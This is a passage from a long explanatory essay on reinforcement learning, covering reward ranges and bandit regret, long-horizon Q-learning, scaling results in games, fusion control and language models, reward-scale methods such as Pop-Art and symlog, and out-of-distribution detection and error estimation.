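In all these proofs, rewards or costs have known limits. In Slivkins's textbook, average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's uncertainty about an action it has tried n times is

√(2 log(T) / n).

One standard algorithm adds this number to each action's average reward so far and picks the action with the highest total. The formula has no term for the scale of the rewards, so it is correct only when the assumed range is accurate.

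Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 1% chance of giving 100 and otherwise gives nothing, for an average of 1. An agent that assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1 has 10,000 trials. If the second action keeps giving nothing, the agent tries it only 63 times. There is a 53% chance that all 63 tries give nothing, in which case the agent's total reward is about 5,000. Always choosing the second action would have given about 10,000 on average.

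A designer can avoid this mistake by assuming a range of 0 to 100, but the uncertainty is then 100 times as large. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of n, the agent needs 100² = 10,000 times as many trials to become equally sure about an action. Choosing a very wide range to be safe therefore adds trials even if large rewards never occur.

Fast learning is harder to guarantee when the upper limit on rewards is unknown. If the range is known, good algorithms keep total regret growing only as fast as log T on any particular problem. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020) proves that no algorithm can achieve this rate across all bounded reward distributions without knowing the upper limit, even if it knows the lower one. This is because a thousand disappointing trials can't rule out a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous reward. An agent can achieve logarithmic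 regret without knowing the limits if it knows that each action's rewards are spread evenly over some interval. The theorem also doesn't prevent average regret from falling to zero, and some methods learn the scale of rewards from experience.

Designers of deep reinforcement learning systems have often set the ranges of variables by hand. DeepMind's original Atari agent counted every increase in the score as 1 and every decrease as −1, so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scoring. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet is worth 10 points and eating a ghost at least 200, but the agent received the same reward for both, so it had no incentive to prefer ghosts to pellets.

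C51, a later DeepMind algorithm, predicts a probability for each of 51 possible totals of discounted future reward. In its Atari experiments, these totals were evenly spaced from −10 to 10. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the true total can be as high as 100. C51 treats totals of 15 and 40 both as 10, so the agent cannot rank them. Limits of −1,000 and 1,000 would have put neighbouring totals 40 apart instead of 0.4, making ordinary outcomes harder to distinguish.

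Control tasks also usually have limits on states and actions. The tutorial *Reinforcement learning for Control* uses a chemical process with two state variables, a concentration and a temperature, and one control, which its code keeps between 295 and 305. *Real time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an agent to maximise a reactor's output of a valuable hydrocarbon, and lowers its reward when process variables leave their prescribed bounds. *Discrete Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the software package Korali, lists settings for the lower and upper bounds of every state and action variable.

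An incorrect range can cause different problems depending on the variable:

- **A state variable leaves its range.** Software that cuts readings off at 40 degrees makes 40 and 60 look the same to the agent. Without a cut-off, the agent has to extrapolate. The tenth-degree polynomial of the kind Bellman and Dreyfus used never exceeds 1 in magnitude between −1 and 1, in its usual form, but is about 96,000 at 2. An error of 0.001 in its weight, which is harmless inside the interval, changes the estimated value at 2 by 96.
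- **The limits on an action are too narrow.** If the chemical process could be saved only by lowering the control to 290, an agent with a minimum of 295 would never find out.
- **The limits on an action are too wide.** The agent may then damage equipment while it is exploring.

The examples from industry are weaker evidence than the proofs, because they show that designers use bounds but not that reinforcement learning would fail without them. Many action limits only describe the equipment, such as how far a valve can open. But Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* suggests that power grids have suited reinforcement learning partly because electrical engineers had already supplied "clear bounds and fail-safes".

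### Long horizons

For a time, practical experience also supported the sceptics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) reported answering no whenever someone asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, and thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. One of the main complaints was how much training experience agents needed. The 70% was a personal estimate about the methods of early 2018, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Irpan was also criticising deep reinforcement learning on large problems, where people had the highest hopes for it, and was not confident that the criticisms applied to small ones.

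A more recent criticism is about the number of steps. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (Park, 2025), Seohong Park argues that a widely used family of methods cannot reliably solve problems that require more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards

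r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

The second term is the network's own estimate for the next state, so any bias in it becomes part of the target. Taking the maximum is one source of bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the larger one averages 0.5 instead of 0.

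These biases add up, because the estimate for each state depends on the estimate for the next. If every update adds a bias of 0.01, the total can reach 0.01/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 1 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.999. Park says this is the main reason people almost never use discount factors above 0.999.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve the problem. Their simulated tasks took more than 1,000 steps and included handling cubes, solving puzzles and steering a humanoid robot through a maze. They trained agents on recorded behaviour, using up to a billion examples, about 1,000 times the usual number. They also made learning easier by giving the agents the exact state of the simulation, removing the need to explore, and providing data that covered enough situations for every task to be solvable.

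None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and performance often stopped improving far below the maximum. Larger networks and longer training did not change this. Only shortening the horizon helped throughout. One way to do this is to add up the actual rewards from the next *n* steps before using the network's estimate. If the bias per update stays the same, using *n* = 10 in the example with γ = 0.99 reduces the highest possible total bias from 1 to about 0.1. Methods that split a task into subgoals worked even better.

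Shortening the horizon helped even though the number of variables and their ranges stayed the same. Task length is therefore a separate obstacle, which Chow and Tsitsiklis's formula includes but the claim about variables and bounds leaves out.

Park does not think that all reinforcement learning has this problem. Methods that learn only from fresh attempts by the current policy have scaled well in board games and language models, and they suffer much less from accumulating bias. But they can't make much use of old data. Park estimates that a robot, with a person there to reset it throughout, would need more than several months to produce as many attempts as developers use to train a language model this way. Q-learning and similar methods matter because they reuse data, and one of them taught a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes. This does not conflict with Park's argument about long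 tasks, because walking requires only short-term planning.

### How little each attempt teaches

Fresh attempts also have a drawback when a task is long. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information language models can gain from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. In reinforcement learning, it works through a whole task before receiving feedback on whether it succeeded.

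The more predictable a pass-or-fail result is, the less information it provides on average. This average equals the entropy of the result, which is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A model that already succeeds most of the time therefore learns little from each further success.

| Training | Tokens per signal | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, for most of its length | 1 | About 3 bits |
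| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems | More than 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that take people over an hour | About 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

Ord based the figure of 3 bits on how predictable text is to a model that has already learned a good deal, and checked it against estimates of GPT-4's size and training data. The token counts are rough estimates for 2025 models, because the leading companies do not usually publish them.

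They are also upper limits, as Ord acknowledges. A model may learn less than the limit from text, and designers can give partial credit to provide more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others. For training a model to write programs, knowing whether a program works is much more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless forum comment.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning has succeeded despite this inefficiency because it makes systems very good at narrow tasks. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expected that as companies relied more on reinforcement learning, their models would improve on the tasks used in training and gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

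This makes the claim about few variables easier to defend. A pre-trained language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but a few thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most a few thousand bits, far too few to set all those numbers independently. Reinforcement learning can still succeed if the model needs only a small adjustment, such as relying more often on a method of reasoning that it already uses occasionally. Designers also know the exact range of pass-or-fail rewards, so this training satisfies at least part of the condition about bounds.

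### Situations nobody listed

A list of variables and their ranges can be incomplete. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out situations that nobody foresaw. It borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can put probabilities on events (such as a die landing on six), and Knightian uncertainty, where they cannot, often because nobody has thought of the events.

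Lehman and colleagues identify several simplifying assumptions in the usual formalism:

- The environment in use is the same as in training and will stay the same.
- Episodes are completely separate, so nothing carries over from one to the next.
- The agent is indifferent to the effects of its actions in the distant future.

Their main example is a driving policy trained only in the United States and then used in Britain without further training, which they considered exceedingly ambitious. The example also shows why known ranges might not be enough. Speeds, distances and pixel values in Britain all lie within the ranges the car encountered in America, so checking the bounds of each variable would not reveal that keeping to the right is now a serious mistake. They also mention cars confused by traffic lights carried on a trailer, where every reading is again within its normal range.

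Training harder might even make an agent more fragile, because it can learn to rely on whatever was constant in training. Lehman and colleagues compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007. Financial models assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and lenders took on more and more loans that were safe only if this was true.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. A designer could similarly have an agent assign a probability to every environment it might meet. Lehman and colleagues reply that someone must first define the set of possible environments, and that set will leave out whatever the person did not imagine. Making the set extremely broad would reduce this problem, but the covering argument would then apply again, because the agent would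 need data to tell a vast number of possible environments apart.

Researchers train agents on varied environments, and some train them to adapt quickly to new ones. Lehman and colleagues accept that such methods could address their criticism in theory, but argue that they don't in practice. They think most work on robustness prepares agents for kinds of change the experimenter has anticipated.

They look to evolution for an alternative. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the ballast tanks of ships, far outside the conditions in which they had evolved, and spread so successfully that they clogged water pipes. Evolution produces many different organisms and discards those that fail, without needing a list of future dangers.

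The mussels are a selected example, however, because species that arrived in the same way and died out attracted no attention. Lehman and colleagues recognise that evolution works by discarding failures. This limits what a designer can learn from it, because a lineage can survive the deaths of most of its members, but an agent controlling a car or a chemical plant may not get a second attempt.

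## The case that reinforcement learning scales far beyond that

The claim that reinforcement learning works only with a few variables is false as stated. Agents have learned to act well with thousands of inputs and with too many possible actions per step to list. The claim that it needs known bounds is partly right. Agents can learn the scale of their rewards from experience, but usually in settings where someone can restart them after a mistake.

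### Video games and a fusion machine

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. At each step, its network received about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of visible units, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. A game lasted about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess. The system learned by playing against current and earlier versions of itself.

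In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, but the system also won 99% of the rest.

The engineers did simplify the problem by limiting the system to 17 of the game's 117 characters and using hand-written rules to choose what it bought. It also received rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues considered these rewards important for successful training.

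DeepMind's AlphaStar had to choose from an even larger set of actions in StarCraft II, a game of building and commanding armies. Each action specifies what to do, which units do it, where, and when to act next, which gives about 10²⁶ combinations. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

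AlphaStar owed much of this to human data. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, and that stage alone put it above 84% of players. In a smaller experiment, agents that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while those without any reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and that random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

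Reinforcement learning has also controlled a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold hot plasma in place. According to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022), the controller received 90 observations of the plasma. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) report that it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It trained in a simulator, then ran on the real machine without further training. In a test of about 0.9 seconds, its typical error was 0.5% for the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres for the plasma's shape.

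### Language models and the role of pretraining

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, each token it writes is an action. According to Ord's post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GPT-3 has about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 has about 100,000. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) let models write up to 14,336 tokens for each mathematics problem. With 50,000 possible tokens at each step, the number of possible answers of that length has more than 67,000 digits.

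| System | Inputs per step | Choices per step | Steps per attempt | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak controller | 90 measurements | Voltages for 19 coils | About 9,000 | A physics simulator |
| OpenAI Five | About 16,000 numbers | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 20,000 | Games against itself |
| AlphaStar | All observable units and their attributes | About 10²⁶ | Thousands | Human games, then games against other agents |
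| Language model solving mathematics problems | Up to 16,384 tokens | Tens of thousands | Up to 14,336 | Ordinary text, then problems with checkable answers |

A language model can learn in such a large space because pretraining has already made nearly all of those answers extremely unlikely. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training makes the successful attempts more likely (+0.75) and the others less likely (−0.25).

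If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A network that had never learned from text would write gibberish and almost never succeed.

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Developers have since used far more, and OpenAI increased it more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Compute is a poor measure of how much each stage contributes, but Khatri and colleagues also found that a larger pretrained model surpassed a smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which suggests that the starting model matters a great deal.

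Pretraining therefore explains much of the success with language, and imitation explains much of AlphaStar's success. Neither explains OpenAI Five, which learned by playing against itself, or the tokamak controller, which learned from simulated plasma.

### Why many variables need not mean many trials

The covering argument in the previous section assumes that an agent has to try each region of the space separately. OpenAI Five cannot have done this, because even if each of its 16,000 inputs had only two possible values, there would be about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ combinations, and the system trained on only about 10¹³ frames of play. It must have applied what it learned in some situations to a vast number of others.

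Reinforcement learning can work with many variables when a task has a low effective dimension, which is the number of independent directions that matter for it. Suppose an agent has ten dials but the reward depends on only two. For an average regret of 0.1, the covering calculation gave about 10,000 trials with two dials and a trillion with ten. An agent that doesn't know which two dials matter could try each of the 45 possible pairs in turn, taking about 450,000 trials.

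Shared structure can help even when every variable matters. If the reward is the sum of separate contributions from ten dials, each with ten levels, the agent needs to learn only 100 numbers, while a table of all the combinations would have 10 billion entries. OpenAI Five used another kind of sharing. Copies of one network controlled all five characters on a team, so experience with one character also trained the copies controlling the others.

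Raw inputs rarely show which directions matter, so the network has to learn features that do. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), for example, a four-legged robot in a simulated maze had to move away from its goal at first to get around a wall. A 4-layer network rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring the wall, while a 64-layer network's ratings followed the route through the maze.

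Simulators also let agents run many more trials. OpenAI Five trained on about a million frames per second. At that rate, the trials for ten dials would take 12 days instead of 32,000 years. But five more dials would raise the time to about 3,200 years, so speed helps only if the task also has structure that the agent can exploit.

All these trials also have to be scored. A program can check who won a game or whether the answer to a math problem is correct, so people don't have to grade each attempt.

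Effective dimension explains how learning with many variables is possible, but it doesn't predict which tasks an agent will learn. A list of variables doesn't reveal a task's effective dimension, and inferring from an agent's success that the dimension was low would be circular. In StarCraft, an agent exploring on its own was very unlikely to discover how to use aircraft, so AlphaStar relied on human games to learn it.

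### Learning the scale of rewards

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced the fixed reward range of DeepMind's Atari agent with one that the agent learns. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps running averages of the values Y that the network has to predict, and of their squares:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

The network then learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. For example, with μ = 20 and σ = 10, an output of 0.5 stands for 25. If μ rises to 50 and σ to 100, the adjusted output is −0.25, which still stands for 25.

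van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the rescaled values always lie within ±√((1 − β)/β), whatever the size of the original ones. With β = 0.0001, the limit is 100. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and a value of one million arrives. Pop-Art first raises μ to 100 and σ to about 10,000, so the network has to predict about 100. A value of one billion would also become about 100. The disadvantage is that the values 1 and 2 are then only 0.0001 apart on the new scale, and they stay close together until the effect of the outlier fades.

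Pop-Art let the Atari agent learn from the real scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt the more valuable ghosts. It did at least as well as the agent with the fixed range in 32 of 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%. The mean is much higher because the agent made large gains in some games, though it did much worse in others. In Time Pilot, it went after a valuable mothership when a safer strategy would have earned more over the whole game. Both agents planned only about a dozen seconds ahead, and learning the scale of the rewards did not extend that horizon.

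A recent test shows both the value and a limit of this approach. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in a simple game called Catch by different factors:

| Rewards multiplied by | Score without Pop-Art | Score with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art restored the agent's performance when rewards were a thousand times too large, but not when they were a thousand times too small. Designers also still set some limits. The version in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) keeps σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to prevent numerical problems, a known range that spans ten orders of magnitude.

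DreamerV3, an agent from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, compresses numbers with a fixed formula. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, call it symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog behaves like a logarithm for large numbers, leaves small ones almost unchanged, and works for zero and negative numbers. Its inverse, symexp, converts the network's outputs back to the original units. The last column below shows what happens if the network's output is 0.1 too high.

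| Correct value x | symlog(x) | Prediction if the output is 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 110.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11,052 |

For large values, the same error in the output therefore produces about the same percentage error. This also prevents large values from dominating training. If a network predicts 0, its squared error is 100 million times as large when the correct value is 10,000 as when it is 1. After symlog, it is only about 177 times as large.

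DreamerV3 applies symlog to numerical inputs such as sensor readings. Symlog maps readings of 40 and 60 degrees to 3.71 and 4.11, whereas a cut-off at 40 would make them identical. The agent may still act poorly at 60 degrees if it has only experienced temperatures up to 40.

DreamerV3 predicts rewards and future totals by assigning probabilities to a set of possible values and taking their weighted average. The values range from about −485 million to 485 million and are spaced more closely near zero. This range is far wider than C51's, which makes DreamerV3 somewhat less precise for large totals but makes a wrong guess about the scale much less likely.

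When DreamerV3 updates its policy, it also divides the totals of future rewards by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so a few outliers have little effect. It skips this division when the gap is below 1, because enlarging the totals could amplify noise when rewards are rare. The designer therefore still has to avoid making all the rewards tiny.

These methods remove the need to know the scale of ordinary rewards in advance. They do not help with rewards or losses the agent has not yet experienced, so the theorem about unknown upper limits still applies.

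### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains without changing its settings. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. Some provided images and others a short list of numbers, and the size and frequency of rewards varied widely. In most comparisons, DreamerV3 outperformed algorithms that experts had designed or tuned for the domain. It also did much better than PPO, a standard algorithm that was run with the same settings on every task.

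The hardest test was to collect a diamond in Minecraft, where each attempt takes place in a new, randomly generated world without an edge. An agent has to obtain 12 items in sequence, such as an iron pickaxe, and receives only occasional rewards. Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human examples. However, the researchers made blocks easier to break, because an agent that picks actions at random has trouble holding down a key.

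A hundred million steps is about 58 days of play, whereas an experienced person takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The agent learns slowly by human standards, but the number of possible worlds is unlimited, so it cannot have played in all of them.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its policy by practicing on sequences the model generates. Most of its performance depends on features it learns by reconstructing its inputs. Performance fell much more when the researchers stopped reconstruction from shaping these features than when they stopped rewards from doing so. This partly answers Ord's point about how little information a pass-or-fail reward contains. An agent can learn much about its environment from each new image, and then needs rewards mainly to choose its actions.

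### More compute, deeper networks and shorter horizons

Success on individual tasks doesn't show that further investment will bring further improvement. Khatri and colleagues studied this for language models in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that solve a problem, and fitted it to the compute C with an S-shaped curve:

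R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A model that starts at 0.25 with a ceiling of 0.61 and B = 2 has a pass rate of 0.43 at C_mid, 0.54 with twice as much compute, 0.59 with four times as much and 0.60 with eight times as much.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger models also raised it.

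This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve predictably in an enormous space, but each fitted curve still has a ceiling. The main measurements used 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. Performance also improved on a separate mathematics competition, though Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the gains carry over to other kinds of problem.

Wang and colleagues instead increased the depth of the network. Agents that work from numerical states usually have networks of 2 to 5 layers, partly because researchers expected sparse rewards to provide too little information to train larger ones. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with contrastive learning. Their network receives a state, an action and several possible later states, and learns to identify the one that followed in the same attempt. This gives it many comparisons to learn from, even if the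 agent never reaches the goal. The policy learns to choose actions that make the goal a likely later state.

With up to 64 layers, performance was 2 to 5 times as high as with 4 layers on robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times as high on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest multiples are partly due to how badly the small networks did. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. In a maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall in its way, and performance kept improving up to about 1,000 layers.

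Wang and colleagues also compared deeper networks with wider ones on three tasks. The deeper networks had the largest advantage on the humanoid, which had 268 inputs, and the smallest on a robot arm with 17. Three tasks that differ in many other ways cannot establish a trend, but if extra variables made larger networks useless, we would expect the opposite result.

Their results also support part of the covering argument. A better network can learn more from its experience, but it still needs to experience the parts of the environment that matter. In one experiment, a deep and a shallow network learned from the same data, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and had explored too little. Depth also brought little benefit when agents learned only from a fixed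 set of recordings.

Park and colleagues also worked with recordings. They used a simulated combination lock to isolate the effect of the horizon. The agent has to choose correctly between two actions at each state in a long row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The recordings covered every state, so the agent did not need to explore. As the row grew from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary Q-learning, which passes value estimates back one step at a time, got worse faster than a version that passed them back 64 steps at a time. With 4,096 states, the second version needs a chain of only 64 updates to pass an estimate along the whole row.

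They then designed SHARSA, a method that divides a long task into two stages. First, one network uses the recordings to propose several states for the agent to aim for a few steps ahead. A second network estimates how useful each would be for reaching the final goal, and the agent picks the best. Then a third network chooses the actions to get there. Of the methods tested, only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four difficult robot tasks described in the previous section. Neither mastered all four, even with a billion recorded steps, and long horizons therefore remain a limit.

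### What training still requires

All of these agents learned in settings where failure had little consequence. An attempt at Minecraft ends when the player dies or after 30 minutes, and the next begins in a new world. A language model can try the same problem 16 times from the same starting point. The tokamak controller could lose control of the simulated plasma as many times as training required.

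The tokamak is also the example here where known bounds matter most. Degrave and colleagues varied the simulated plasma's pressure and resistance within ranges based on earlier experiments. They ended a simulation if the controller exceeded a machine limit, such as the maximum coil current, or entered conditions that the simulator was known to represent badly. The controller learned to stay within these limits because engineers already knew them.

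Trials also have to be quick. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on training models to manage month-long projects, where one pass-or-fail result per attempt would provide "one bit of learning per month". A program can speed up a project whose outcome depends on how customers or colleagues respond only if someone can simulate those people well enough.

When the environment changes, an agent may need more training. The makers of Dota 2 regularly altered its rules and characters, and OpenAI had to switch to a new version eight days before the match against the world champions. Although the network had learned to handle 16,000 inputs, it still needed practice under the new rules, so the engineers transferred it to the new version and continued training. They modified the system in this way more than 20 times in ten months, as the game and their own design changed.

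Finally, someone has to specify what counts as success. Degrave and colleagues had to write a reward function for each plasma shape, and Khatri and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Wang and colleagues' agents learned without a hand-written reward, but each still needed a goal that a person could express as a state to reach. A position in a maze is easy to express this way, but a goal like running a school well is much harder.

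## Whether a novelty score predicts what the network will do

People usually check for novel inputs to find out whether the network will do its job, such as steering a car correctly. The usefulness of detection therefore depends largely on whether Martin and Elster are right that an unusual input is a sign of unexpected behaviour.

### Four cases

An input can be familiar or novel, and the network can get it right or wrong. The dog-breed app could meet all four combinations:

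| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary portrait of a beagle, labelled "beagle" | An ordinary portrait of a beagle, labelled "foxhound" |
| Novel input | A beagle in a raincoat, labelled "beagle" | A sofa, labelled "Bull Terrier" |

A detector separates novel inputs from familiar ones (the rows of this table), but a user usually wants to separate right answers from wrong ones (the columns). Under semantic shift, every novel input the detector finds is also an error. The app has no correct label for a sofa, for example, so any answer it gives is wrong. Under covariate shift, a correct label exists, and the network may or may not give it.

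Suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them novel, and gets 5% of the familiar ones (45) and 40% of the novel ones (40) wrong. A perfect novelty detector flags only the 100 novel inputs. The network gets 40% of these wrong, compared with 8.5% of all inputs, so a flag is a useful warning. But the detector misses the 45 errors on familiar inputs, more than half of the total. Its AUROC is 1 for telling novel inputs from familiar ones and 0.70 for telling errors from right answers, counting ties as half. If the network got only 5% of the novel inputs wrong, the flags would not help find errors.

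Reinforcement learning has no class labels, so nobody can define a novel input as one that belongs to no known class. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent that has learned to stack cubes. If a larger cube or a sphere replaces one of the cubes, a strict image-based detector flags it because it looks new, but only the sphere requires a skill the agent lacks.

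A more lenient threshold may not help. Seen from the side, a cube is a square, and a sphere of the same width is a circle that covers 79% of that square. Replacing the cube with the sphere changes 21% of the square's area, while replacing it with a cube 1.5 times as wide adds 125%. A score that counts changed pixels would be about six times as high for the larger cube, which is harmless, as for the sphere. To rank them correctly, the score would have to depend on whether the top is flat and not on size, and designing such a score requires knowing what matters for stacking.

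Fraunhofer calls the usual workaround the "everything new is dangerous" assumption. The designer checks only whether the agent has met an input before, without judging whether it can handle it. This is cautious, but it gives up the agent's ability to generalize, which is often the reason for using a neural network.

### Three things to predict

Someone who asks what a network will do under distribution shift may want to know any of the following:

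- whether it is likely to make an error on a particular input
- how large its average error will be over many inputs
- which behaviour will appear, such as whether the robot drops the sphere, freezes or knocks over the tower.

Pomerleau's reconstruction error rose and fell with the vehicle's steering error, but even a perfect forecast of an error's size would not show whether the vehicle would veer left or right. An insurer might need only the average error, but an engineer deciding where to put a barrier against falling blocks needs to know which way they will fall.

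### Estimating the average error

Novelty is easier to detect in a batch of inputs than in a single input, because small differences add up. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared tests of whether a batch comes from the same source as the training data. They changed sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some classes, and measured how often each test detected the change.

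The best test used the classifier's own softmax outputs. For each of the ten classes, it compares the probabilities the classifier gives that class on familiar images with those it gives on the new batch, and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Ten comparisons give ten chances of a false alarm, so the test requires a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005 in at least one of them. These are the shares of shifts it detected:

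| Images in the new batch | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

A test can detect a shift that does no harm. In one experiment, the familiar images showed objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new ones showed the same objects from 180 to 355 degrees. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate from the new angles. The test also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this shift was also harmless.

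To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell new images from familiar ones. They obtained the correct labels for the images it most confidently classified as new, then checked the original network's answers against them. This required between a thousandth and a hundredth of the labels needed for the whole batch. Some labels were still necessary because a test that uses only inputs cannot determine whether the network gets a novel input right.

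Other methods try to do without new labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which works like this:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled familiar examples that it did not train on. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
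3. Count how many of the new, unlabelled inputs exceed 0.7. If 72% do, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

The method can be right about the average but wrong about many individual inputs. Among the familiar examples, some answers above the threshold are wrong and an equal number below it are right, so the two kinds of mistake cancel. The estimate stays accurate when the inputs shift as long as these mistakes still cancel. Garg and colleagues tested the method on corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets, and groups missing from the training data. Its estimates were 2 to 4 times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

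Disagreement between models gives another estimate of error. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of the new inputs, at least one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%. This lower limit holds under any shift and requires no labels, but the true average could be far higher, because two networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

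Both methods miss a shift in which newsletters start to count as spam, because the filter stays as confident and two copies of it agree as often while its accuracy falls. They can also fail when the inputs do change. For example, average thresholded confidence would count as correct many of the confident but wrong labels that Li and colleagues found for pictures of striped surfaces. No estimate that uses only old labels and new inputs can avoid such failures in general, because the same data is compatible with different sets of right answers. The estimates work when a shift lowers the network's confidence and accuracy in roughly the same proportion. Many shifts do, but using the estimates on a new shift means assuming that it will too.

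### Confidence in individual answers

Softmax scores measure uncertainty about the label, which Li and colleagues criticize, but this is not a drawback when the aim is to predict errors. A network that splits its probability between "mug" and "keyboard" is more likely to be wrong, even if the photograph is familiar. Confidence can therefore help identify familiar inputs that the network gets wrong, which a novelty detector is not designed to catch.

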